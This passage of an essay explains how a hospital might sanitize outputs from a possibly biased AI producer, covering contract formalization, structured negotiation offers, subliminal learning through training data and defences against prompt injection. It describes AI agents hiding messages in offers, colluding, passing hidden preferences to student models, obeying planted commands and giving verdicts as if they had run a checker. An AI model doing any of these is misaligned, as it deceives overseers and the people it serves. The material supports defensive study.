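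A formula gives one answer for each value of d, but someone has to decide the value of d. For example, if 90 of 100 boxes arrive on time, the clause doesn't specify whether Norvane has delivered the order. Turning a legal text into code requires many such decisions, and a producer that does the job can make them in its own favour.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of European Union law into trees of conditions joined by words such as "and" and "or". Another model matched the conditions across trees, and a logic program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. Even trees with very similar structures gave different verdicts in many cases.

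The models split evenly over whether one provision of the EU's AI Act bans police from using AI to categorize people by race from their biometric data. Legal commentators disagree about that too, so the models hadn't simply made a mistake. The method can miss differences or report ones that don't exist if the matching is wrong, and Vernie and Grabmair had no independent way to check the matching. The method would still be useful to the hospital, whose lawyers could have several models formalize a draft contract and then, before anyone signs, settle the cases on which the models disagree.

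Real contracts also rely on unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements in which earlier annotators had judged whether a clause supported or contradicted a statement. Under strict logic, 89 of those judgments no longer held, because they needed an extra assumption. For instance, a clause may limit the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Unless the agreement states that purpose, the clause does not logically rule out using the information for purposes outside the agreement.

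The same team had models translate clauses into logic, then compared the models' own verdicts with those of a separate logic program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's verdict matched the human label in 83.0% of cases, and the program's matched in 74.5%. The program often couldn't reach a verdict because the translation lacked an assumption it needed. But the models sometimes gave a verdict as if they had run the program when they hadn't. A hospital that wants a logical guarantee therefore has to run the program itself and accept that the result will often be "unclear".

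In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system attach to each answer a proof that it complies with a published rule. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes the rule φ, which a computer can always evaluate. An answer y to a set of signed inputs x complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and a proof checker confirms this before anyone uses the answer. The user also records, in a log that nobody can alter, a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof and time, and reveals the proof only in an audit. One of their working examples is a tax calculation.

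How much choice this leaves the producer depends on φ. If φ allows only one amount of tax, the producer has no choice. If it accepts any of 64 lawful schemes for dividing the hospital's costs, the producer has 6 bits of choice, and every option comes with a valid proof. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, false inputs and errors in the rule itself. Given a signed delivery note, their method could therefore confirm what Norvane owes under the late-delivery formula. The hospital's lawyers would still have to decide whether 90 boxes out of 100 count as a delivery.

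## Negotiation

Suppose the hospital and Norvane each use an AI agent to negotiate their contract, and Norvane's agent writes: "We can do $5.20 a box by 3 May, but my director won't go any lower. We've loved working with you, and your buyers are welcome to visit our plant in Lisbon."

The message makes an offer. The remark about the director signals resolve, whether or not it is true, and the friendly words build trust. The trip to Lisbon could be a courtesy or the start of a side agreement. Each part gives the hospital information but is also meant to change what the hospital does next. Removing the tone from a delivery report leaves its facts intact, but in a negotiation the tone may help to close the deal.

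Sanitizing a negotiation means letting the agents exchange only structured offers, each consisting of a price, a delivery date and a warranty length. This stops Norvane's agent from flattering the hospital or planting instructions for the hospital's agent. It also stops the hospital's agent, the producer here, from hiding a message to Norvane in its prose.

### Counting an offer

An offer with 100 possible prices, 10 possible delivery dates and 5 possible warranty lengths can take 5,000 different values, so it carries at most 12.3 bits. A 250-character message could carry about 150 bits, at the rate measured for a chatbot's ordinary answers.

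The bits add up over several rounds, because the agent chooses again each time. The hospital can reduce the total with coarser steps, fewer fields or fewer offers:

| Form | Possible offers | One offer | Two offers | Five offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prices, 10 dates, 5 warranties | 5,000 | 12.3 bits | 24.6 bits | 61.4 bits |
| 20 prices, 5 dates, 2 warranties | 200 | 7.6 bits | 15.3 bits | 38.2 bits |
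| 100 prices only | 100 | 6.6 bits | 13.3 bits | 33.2 bits |
| 20 prices only | 20 | 4.3 bits | 8.6 bits | 21.6 bits |

A rule against taking back concessions helps too. If the hospital's agent can only raise its price or repeat it, five offers from 100 prices carry at most 26.5 bits instead of 33.2.

These limits can prevent the hospital from making a deal. Suppose Norvane won't accept less than $5.05 a box and the hospital won't pay more than $5.20. With steps of 5 cents they have four prices to agree on, but with steps of 25 cents they have none, because the form allows no price between $5.00 and $5.25.

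Even the smallest form in the table can't protect the hospital's most valuable secret, the highest price it would pay. If that is one of 100 possible prices, an agent acting in Norvane's favor can reveal it with 6.6 bits, about half of what a single full offer can carry. As with the patient files, the hospital is safer if the agent never sees the limit and a separate program rejects any final deal above it. But the agent may bargain less well because it won't know which offers are worth pursuing.

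### Messages hidden in bids

Companies bidding for American radio licences in the 1990s communicated using only the amounts they bid. From August 1996 to January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets, all at once. Companies bid in whole dollars, and everyone could see who had bid what. Bids often ran into the millions, so a company could put a market's number in the last three digits at almost no cost.

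*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). After the two companies had outbid each other there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378, ending in Rochester's market number, for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead. McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest punished it the same way in another Iowa market, and USWest won Rochester.

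Six of the 153 bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated without them. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On two of the three blocks of frequencies, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. The evidence of intent is circumstantial, though, and prices weren't appreciably lower in the markets won after a signal.

The FCC responded by making bidders in later auctions choose each bid from a fixed menu, often of nine amounts (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). A choice among nine amounts can convey at most about 3.2 bits, while a market number takes about 9.

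But a company could still send a message by choosing which licence to bid on. In a 2006 auction where companies chose each bid from a menu of nine, Cavalier Wireless challenged T-Mobile's lead in Hawaii. T-Mobile retook Hawaii and, in the same round, bid for the only time in the auction on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was ahead. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the auction was over, which made it harder for a company to know which rival to punish.

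Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and found signs that the new rules had limited this kind of coordination, although the licences and the industry had also changed. The hospital can copy the menu, but it can't make its offers anonymous, because Norvane knows who they come from.

### What people lose without free text

The best field evidence on what negotiators lose without free text comes from eBay Germany. Until 23 May 2016, its buyers and sellers could haggle only by exchanging numbers. The company then let people add messages of up to 250 characters on its website but not in its phone app.

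Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, studied 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before and after the change, using buyers on phones as the comparison group. The share of negotiations that ended in a sale rose by about 0.4 percentage points more for desktop buyers than for phone buyers. Only about 6% of desktop negotiations included a message, so the team attributed the whole difference to those negotiations. On that basis, messages raised the chance of a sale by 7.4 to 7.7 percentage points, a 14% reduction in failed negotiations. The average chance of a sale across the sample was 44%.

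The effect grew for four weeks and then levelled off. Sellers, who bargain more often than buyers, gradually settled on similar messages. Messages resembling those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed. Explanations based on cost seemed to help, while gushing could backfire.

Backus and colleagues had a large sample and a good comparison group, but people chose when to write, and they wrote more often about expensive items. The benefit might be smaller for people who chose not to write. But some users may have arranged to complete the sale outside eBay to avoid its fees, which is the kind of side agreement a sanitizer should block. The study would count those sales as failures, so the true benefit could be larger.

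The same data suggest that limiting the number of rounds would affect fewer people. About 22% of the negotiations went to three or more rounds, and 9% to four or more.

Laboratory experiments can measure the loss more directly because the researchers know what each side would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side knows only its own limit, and either side's limit could be the higher one, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. Each side gains by exaggerating, and sometimes both exaggerate so much that a worthwhile deal fails.

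For example, suppose the hospital's limit and Norvane's are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $8 a box. Under the best possible rule, they trade only when the hospital's limit is at least $2 above Norvane's, which captures 84% of the gains they could have made with full information.

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, tested a rule of this kind. A buyer and a seller submitted prices at the same time and traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Pairs who could talk beforehand did better than the theoretical maximum, especially face to face, mostly by agreeing on a single price to submit. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, found that pairs who communicated first, in person or in writing, achieved 98% of the possible gains.

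Talking doesn't always work that well. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) reports a later experiment with different values, in which talking helped but didn't achieve full efficiency because some traders lied about their limits.

Most theories predict that talk won't help rational bargainers, since each has a reason to mislead the other. The human results therefore probably depend on people lying less than is in their interest. An AI agent might not be as reluctant to lie, so the hospital can't use the figures from eBay and the laboratory to estimate how much its agents would lose.

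### Experiments with AI negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an MIT-led team (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

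Warm agents closed more deals in every scenario. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points overall, despite earning fewer per deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal but created less total value for the two sides. Entrants wrote their own agents' instructions, so warm agents may have differed in other ways too.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used free text to manipulate its counterparts into revealing their bargaining positions, and they rated it among the worst agents in the competition. Restricting agents to structured offers would have blocked that tactic, but it would have had less effect on the private planning that helped another agent achieve the best combined score. That agent analysed its goals, limits and likely counterpart before negotiating, and reached agreement 81% of the time.

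Tone mattered less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents bargained in ordinary language, with no set protocol. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a bicycle bought by an agent that haggled in the style of an exasperated cowboy. Some employees asked for tough bargaining, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on prices, once the company accounted for their higher asking prices.

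The choice of model made more difference. In parallel runs of the market, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People whose agents used the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair, so they apparently didn't notice the disadvantage.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's market was far smaller, used more capable models and involved colleagues, and it compared tough instructions with the rest, not degrees of warmth. Both experiments allowed free text, so neither measured what agents would lose if they could only make structured offers. If skill lies mainly in choosing good numbers, both stronger agents and hostile ones would keep much of their advantage when limited to structured offers.

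Software can also negotiate without a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament for markets such as freight brokering that included rule-based and search programs. It also cites a study in which a language model choosing its moves directly lost most of the tested games to a system that combined an explicit model of the game with search. For routine haggling, the hospital might therefore do without prose and use a program it can inspect.

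### A mediator as the sanitizer

If the agents do write prose, a mediator can stand between them. It receives each message, extracts the terms and passes on only a standard form. The message about Lisbon becomes:

- Price: $5.20 a box
- Delivery: 3 May
- Warranty: not stated

The mediator should send the form back to Norvane for approval first, because even a small misreading could change the offer. It should also return an incomplete offer instead of guessing the warranty. The hospital can avoid exposing a language model to hostile text by having the agents fill in the form themselves and using a simple program to reject everything else.

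A form can also include a short list of reasons. The hospital could let each offer cite one of eight, such as higher material costs, a fixed budget or a competing bid, which would add 3 bits to the offer. The eBay results suggest that a cost-based reason may be useful, though that study didn't test reasons chosen from a list. Unless the mediator asks for proof, a party could give a false reason.

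The mediator could go further by privately asking each side for its limit. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the mediator would announce the price halfway between them. Otherwise it would say only that there was no deal. This removes most of the opportunity to signal, but each side would still have a reason to misstate its limit, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also applies.

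Standard forms don't stop two agents from using permitted offers to cooperate against the people they represent. Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in card games, where two players may secretly share information about their hands. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) presents a way to play over a network without giving cheaters any extra means of communicating.

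Secure protocols need random choices, and a cheat can hide undetectable messages in those choices. The researchers solved this by dividing the protocol into two stages. The players make all their random choices before the game starts, when nobody has seen a card and there is nothing new to reveal. During the game, each move has exactly one valid message, which is its normal form, and the honest players stop if they receive anything else.

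The random secrets must also be unknown to a cheat's accomplice. Each player therefore puts a random string for every other player in a sealed envelope, and the players put all the envelopes on the table before anyone receives one. As long as one player is honest, a cheat's secret depends on a string that the accomplice can't predict.

The method has strict requirements:

- The game has a limited number of players and stages.
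- Everyone can see every move.
- The players have physical envelopes or another private channel for the setup, and send everything else to the whole group.
- They have no other way to communicate during the game.

Lepinski and colleagues proved that the first two conditions and the private channel are necessary for a general solution. Even a small change to the rules can matter. Their method works for poker if everyone sees which cards a player replaces, but no such protocol exists if the other players learn only how many.

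A glove auction could meet these conditions if it had a fixed menu, a limited number of rounds and public bids, but not if it allowed private concessions. The protocol also can't prevent players from signaling through their bids, as T-Mobile did with its bid on Columbia, or through the timing of those bids, though the hospital can release all bids at a set hour. It can't stop players from agreeing on a plan beforehand either, and copies of the same AI model might not need to discuss one.

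Later cryptographers replaced the envelopes with a mediator that handles every message. An honest mediator prevents the extra communication. Even if the mediator is dishonest, the players still have the usual guarantees of a secure protocol.

### When the parties don't yet know the options

Structured offers work well for haggling over a single issue. If the hospital wants a standard box of gloves and only the price is left to negotiate, the whole offer can be a single number. Some deals that a conversation might have saved will fail, but the hospital can usually go to another supplier.

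*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021) explains that parties bargaining over several issues can bundle them, use one to get a better deal on another, or leave out an issue that stands in the way of agreement. A form can handle some of this. Suppose early delivery is worth $5,000 to the hospital and costs Norvane $1,000. A form with fields for date and price can express an offer of early delivery for an extra $3,000, which would make both sides $2,000 better off. If the agents had to settle each field separately, they could miss this trade.

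A form can't list an option that nobody has thought of. The hospital may have an empty basement where Norvane could store gloves, which would save Norvane the rent on a warehouse and give the hospital instant deliveries. Neither side will propose this unless somebody mentions the basement. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another agent accepted after a long discussion. A form for selling used goods would probably not have included that option.

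The hospital can separate the search for options from the bargaining. Hospital and Norvane staff could first talk freely and list the issues, and their agents could then exchange offers on a form. If an agent finds a new option during the negotiation, it could send the idea to a person on its own side, who would decide whether to add a field to the form. A field with four choices adds 2 bits to every offer. This process keeps each agent's prose away from the other side, but it is slow, and the staff may miss an idea that two capable agents would have found together.

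Diplomacy is harder to divide this way, because the parties may still be working out what they are negotiating about, and they may be unable to make some offers openly. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly agreed not to invade the island. Robert Kennedy also privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. A mediator that passed on only the public terms would have blocked the promise about Turkey.

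## Outputs that train or instruct other AI systems

So far, a person has judged which outputs are equivalent. "Norvane can deliver by May" and "Norvane is able to deliver by May" mean the same to a buyer, but an AI model may respond to them differently. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into numbers. Different tokens lead to different calculations, so text that the hospital has cleaned for its staff may not be clean for an AI model.

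The difference rarely matters when a model reads one sentence and answers one question. It matters more when somebody trains a model on thousands of examples, because training makes the model more likely to produce those exact tokens and any pattern the examples share. An AI agent might also obey instructions in the text it reads. If a supplier's email contains "cancel all other orders", the agent might cancel them, whereas a clerk would ignore the instruction.

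### A preference hidden in numbers

Suppose the hospital trains its own small model to answer suppliers' emails, using examples that the producer writes. The producer favours Norvane, so the hospital deletes every example that mentions gloves or suppliers. The new model might still favour Norvane. Researchers call it subliminal learning when one model passes a trait to another through training data that doesn't mention the trait. They call the producer the teacher and the new model the student.

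Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
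4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that when Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that preferred owls, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than it had before training. Traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning. A teacher trained to behave badly passed on bad behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

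The outputs have more than enough capacity for such a signal. An answer of ten numbers between 0 and 999 can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 such answers can carry about a million. Encoding a preference for one of eight suppliers takes only 3 bits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect, summarized in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). If the student starts from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher, one small enough training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

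### Faithful paraphrases from a biased producer

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They started with 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. A teacher model that had been told to love a certain animal paraphrased each sentence many times, under strict instructions to keep the meaning. Another model scored every paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words connected with the animal. They then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

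For dolphins and eagles, they also tried sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often the student chose the animal than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
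| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly, and the owl preference, which had transferred well through numbers, had no significant effect here. Where the effect was strong, insulting the animal made little difference. A second model checked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 1% to 2% of those the first had accepted, so changes of meaning probably don't explain the result. However, no person checked the paraphrases systematically, and the researchers tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 nano.

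In this experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases itself, so it still chose all the wording. The experiment therefore doesn't test paraphrasing as a sanitizer, where a different model would rewrite the text. It does show that checking a text's meaning isn't enough to make it safe as training data.

### Paraphrases by another model

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether a trusted model could learn mathematics from a more capable one without picking up its preferences. The teacher was a Qwen model told to prefer owls, wolves or elephants, and the student was a larger Llama model that was weaker at mathematics. The teacher's answers were 60% general chat and 40% olympiad mathematics. The researchers removed any answers that hinted at the animal, and the student then rewrote the remaining data before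 learning from it.

| What the student rewrote | Chose the teacher's animal | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| The questions only | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| The answers, each as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers removed most of the preference for an animal but also much of the gain in mathematics, partly because the student's versions were often far shorter than the originals. Rewriting them in pieces of roughly 1,400 characters cut the preference by about two thirds and lowered the mathematics score by only four points. For the hospital, this result is the most encouraging evidence about paraphrased training data, although a preference for an animal may be easier or harder to remove than a harmful trait.

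In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate poisoning of training data. When another model paraphrased every answer, the hidden preference usually weakened but survived, even in student models from other model families.

Both studies found that paraphrasing weakens the signal. They differ on how much remains, but they used different data and traits, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Some signal may remain because the teacher's choices of content survive a paraphrase. Leaving 2 bits of hidden information in a single essay may be acceptable, but at 2 bits per answer, the 16,000 answers in Prasanna and colleagues' training set would hold 32,000 bits, all of which could push the student in the same direction.

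Replacing all the producer's wording might not be enough if the producer also selects the examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions a method in which a biased model only scores existing data, and the examples it agrees with become the training set. The hospital should therefore choose the questions itself and draw its examples at random.

### One direction inside the model

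Training on lists of numbers can give a model a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it more cheerful.

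The team measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations. If h is the activations and x is a request to continue some numbers, the teacher's vector is

v = average over x of [h(animal instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

They measured the student's vector the same way, comparing its activations before and after training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and experiments confirmed that they mattered:

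- Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the animal instruction still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer.
- Adding the vector to a model with no such instruction made its numbers pass on the preference.
- Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait.

The vector that gives the model its liking for cats affects everything the model writes. It makes "cat" more likely when the model names an animal, and it slightly changes which digits come next when the model continues a list of numbers. A student model that learns to imitate those digits gradually acquires the vector, and therefore the liking for cats. A person who reads the list sees only numbers because they don't have the vector.

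This account explains why some traits don't pass on. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the model choose that animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either. It also explains why the effect is usually strongest between copies of one model, since a vector that stands for cats in one model changes the digits differently in another. But it doesn't explain the whole effect, because in one of the two main models, adding the student's vector didn't fully reproduce the preference, and removing it didn't fully eliminate the preference.

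### What weakens the transfer

Using a student with a different base model usually reduces transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer largely failed between model families, as the single-direction account predicts. However, in a study by Prasanna and colleagues, the teacher and student came from different companies, and a third of the student's answers still named the teacher's animal. The researchers suspect that a liking for an animal is simple enough to transfer between model families, and that their student may have learned to mention the animal more often without preferring it. The hospital can lower its risk by choosing a student unrelated to the producer, but some risk may remain.

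Changing the prompt also weakens the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with its usual opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Afterwards it did so in up to 50.4% of answers when the same instruction came first, but in 12.9% with no instruction. A hospital that tested the model with only one prompt could therefore miss a preference that appears with another.

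Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. One of them, Llama 3.1, did pick up preferences under LoRA, although Nief and colleagues had seen no effect in that model. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. Avoiding LoRA is therefore a sensible precaution, but it hasn't been proven to prevent subliminal learning.

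Prasanna and colleagues diluted the data by replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's answers with the trusted student's. This reduced the preference, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that mixing data from teachers with different biases also helps, but few hospitals have several equally capable producers whose biases are unrelated.

Using fewer examples worked better. When Prasanna and colleagues trained the student on 1,000 answers sixteen times instead of 16,000 answers once, the preference fell from 34% to 2% and the student did just as well in mathematics. They think repetition may lead the student to memorize the wording instead of absorbing the pattern behind it, but they haven't established the cause. A smaller set also gives the producer less text in which to hide anything and is easier to paraphrase carefully and check.

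Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, left the data alone and changed the training. Their method minimizes

imitation error + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the student's predictions have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The student is therefore held close to its old habits early on, when it would otherwise begin to pick up the trait.

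Across five small models that learned mathematical reasoning, the penalty reduced the average rise in the teacher's preference from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The average gain in mathematics hardly changed, at 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although one Llama model's gain was 7.3 points smaller. In another test, the teacher reasoned in French. A student trained without the penalty answered English questions in French 75% of the time on average during training, while a student trained with it stayed at its original 5.5%. The student trained with the penalty also learned less mathematics, solving 51.8% of problems instead of 59.1%.

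Rewording only the questions often failed in this study, but Prasanna and colleagues found that it helped somewhat. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on harmful behaviour but couldn't do so reliably, so they don't know whether their penalty would stop it.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Some defences work only if the user knows which trait to suppress. Prasanna and colleagues could suppress a preference for owls by telling the student model during training that it loved owls, which made training less likely to instil the preference. Telling it that it loved animals in general worked less well. A hospital that suspects its producer of some bias usually doesn't know which one, so it would struggle to use this defence.

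In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published a method for looking for an unknown trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. The producer writes several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the same model on each. They reason that a trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while skills such as arithmetic or summarizing matter more for some tasks than for others. They therefore look for a change that is consistent across tasks, even if it is small.

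Suppose that in three training runs a trait changes the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a skill changes them in another direction by 9, 3 and 3. The average changes are 1 and 5, so the average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, and now the trait dominates. With many overlapping directions, the same calculation is

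u ∝ S⁻¹ m

where m is the average change to the weights, S records how the changes vary together across datasets, and u is the estimated direction of the trait.

The researchers tested this on ten kinds of data, including lists of names, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. For each kind they measured, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the trained model. In every case, some setting eliminated the animal preference without hurting the model's performance on the task. When they instead pushed the model far along the direction, it named the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to somebody who didn't know what to look for.

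The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that appears only in certain circumstances. If the producer favoured Norvane only in emails about surgical gloves, the change might not be consistent across tasks. All the tests used one model, one form of LoRA and animal preferences.

### Text that a model may obey

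Text can redirect an AI model without retraining it. An AI agent typically receives its instructions and the material it works on as one continuous text, so it may follow commands that somebody has planted in the material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Paraphrasing the material offers little protection, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the commands.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models to keep commands hidden in untrusted text from reaching a model that could carry them out. Only a quarantined model, which can't take any action, reads the text. A separate privileged model takes the actions. If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, it stores the address under a label, and the privileged model can instruct a program to send something to whatever address the label stands for.

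This works for simple jobs, but the privileged model can't base a decision on something it isn't allowed to see. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, give three jobs that break when the model that acts sees none of the content:

- A shopping agent can't judge a product from its reviews.
- A scheduling agent can't tell when the other person is free.
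- An agent that repairs software can't read the report of the fault, so it has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files contains it.

Their solution lets the quarantined model pass on values of certain types: whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and choices from a list that the designer has checked. The shopping agent gets two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent uses the median scores, so a single malicious review has little influence. The scheduling agent gets a list of time slots, and the repair agent gets the kind of fault, the file number and the lines to examine.

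In the repair agent, a model that has read hostile text can still help choose between plans. A clean model, which has seen only the typed values, writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the original report compares them and returns only the number of the best one. The judge's knowledge of the report improves the decision, but its answer can carry at most 1.6 bits of information.

No attack succeeded against the protected agents in any of the three cases, and Jacob and colleagues judge that all three agents stayed useful. The shopping task was hard even for the unprotected agent, which bought exactly what the customer wanted only 21.8% of the time.

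### A supplier's email as a form

The hospital could treat emails from suppliers the same way. A quarantined model reads each email and fills in a form for the agent that places orders:

| Field | Permitted values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of eight | 3 bits |
| Kind of message | Offer, delay, complaint or other | 2 bits |
| Date | Any day in the next year | 8.5 bits |
| Price per box | 3.00 to 6.99 | 8.6 bits |

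The form carries about 22 bits, while a 200-word email could carry about 700 at the rate measured for a chatbot's ordinary answers. Limiting the size of numbers matters as much as restricting their type, because an integer of unlimited length could encode a whole letter. Jacob and colleagues restrict the length of lists for a similar reason.

A form can also contain false information. A hostile email might trick the quarantined model into reporting a price of 3.00 when Norvane offered 5.20. Jacob and colleagues deliberately exclude such deception from their guarantee, which covers only injected commands. The ordering agent should therefore check the price against the signed offer before buying.

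### Deciding what to do before reading

An agent can also choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent, all meant to prevent untrusted text it has read from triggering a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
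|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Influence the pick, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The agent lists its actions before reading any data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model that acts handles untrusted text only by its label | Make the labelled text false |
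| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program, which then processes the data | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the agent writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

Suppose a manager asks an agent to send today's delivery schedule to the head of surgery. Under the second pattern, the agent commits to reading the schedule and then emailing that one person. A command hidden in the schedule can't add a recipient or start a payment, but it can alter the email's contents. If the head of surgery uses an AI assistant, the altered email might then pass a malicious command to that assistant.

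CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the fifth pattern. The agent writes a short program that might read the schedule, have a quarantined model tidy it, and email the result. The agent writes this program before anyone opens the schedule, so a person or another program can inspect the program first, and the hospital can sanitize it like any other code. But CaMeL doesn't ensure that the tidied text is accurate.

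Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns rule out some tasks, and what is lost depends on what the agent needs to learn as it works. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made in advance can't use information that appears only during the task, unless the system allows new plans or some restricted feedback. Without either, a hospital agent that had planned to order 40 boxes from Norvane would still order them even if Norvane's latest email announced a recall.

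Adding a field for recalls would fix that case, but a form for emails, like a form for offers, can't cover information that its designers didn't anticipate. If Norvane writes that its gloves now contain latex, and the form covers only dates and prices, the agent wouldn't see the change and could order gloves that are dangerous for patients with a latex allergy. The agent would also miss an unusual complaint or the explanation for a delay.

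The hospital can catch some of these cases by adding a yes-or-no field for emails that contain something the form doesn't cover. When the field is marked, the agent stops and sends the email to a member of staff, who can read about the latex without automatically obeying the instruction in the sentence after it. The field adds only one bit, but a hostile sender can trigger it to waste people's time, and a quarantined model that has been tricked can leave the field unmarked.

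## Oversight when the wording has to stay as it is

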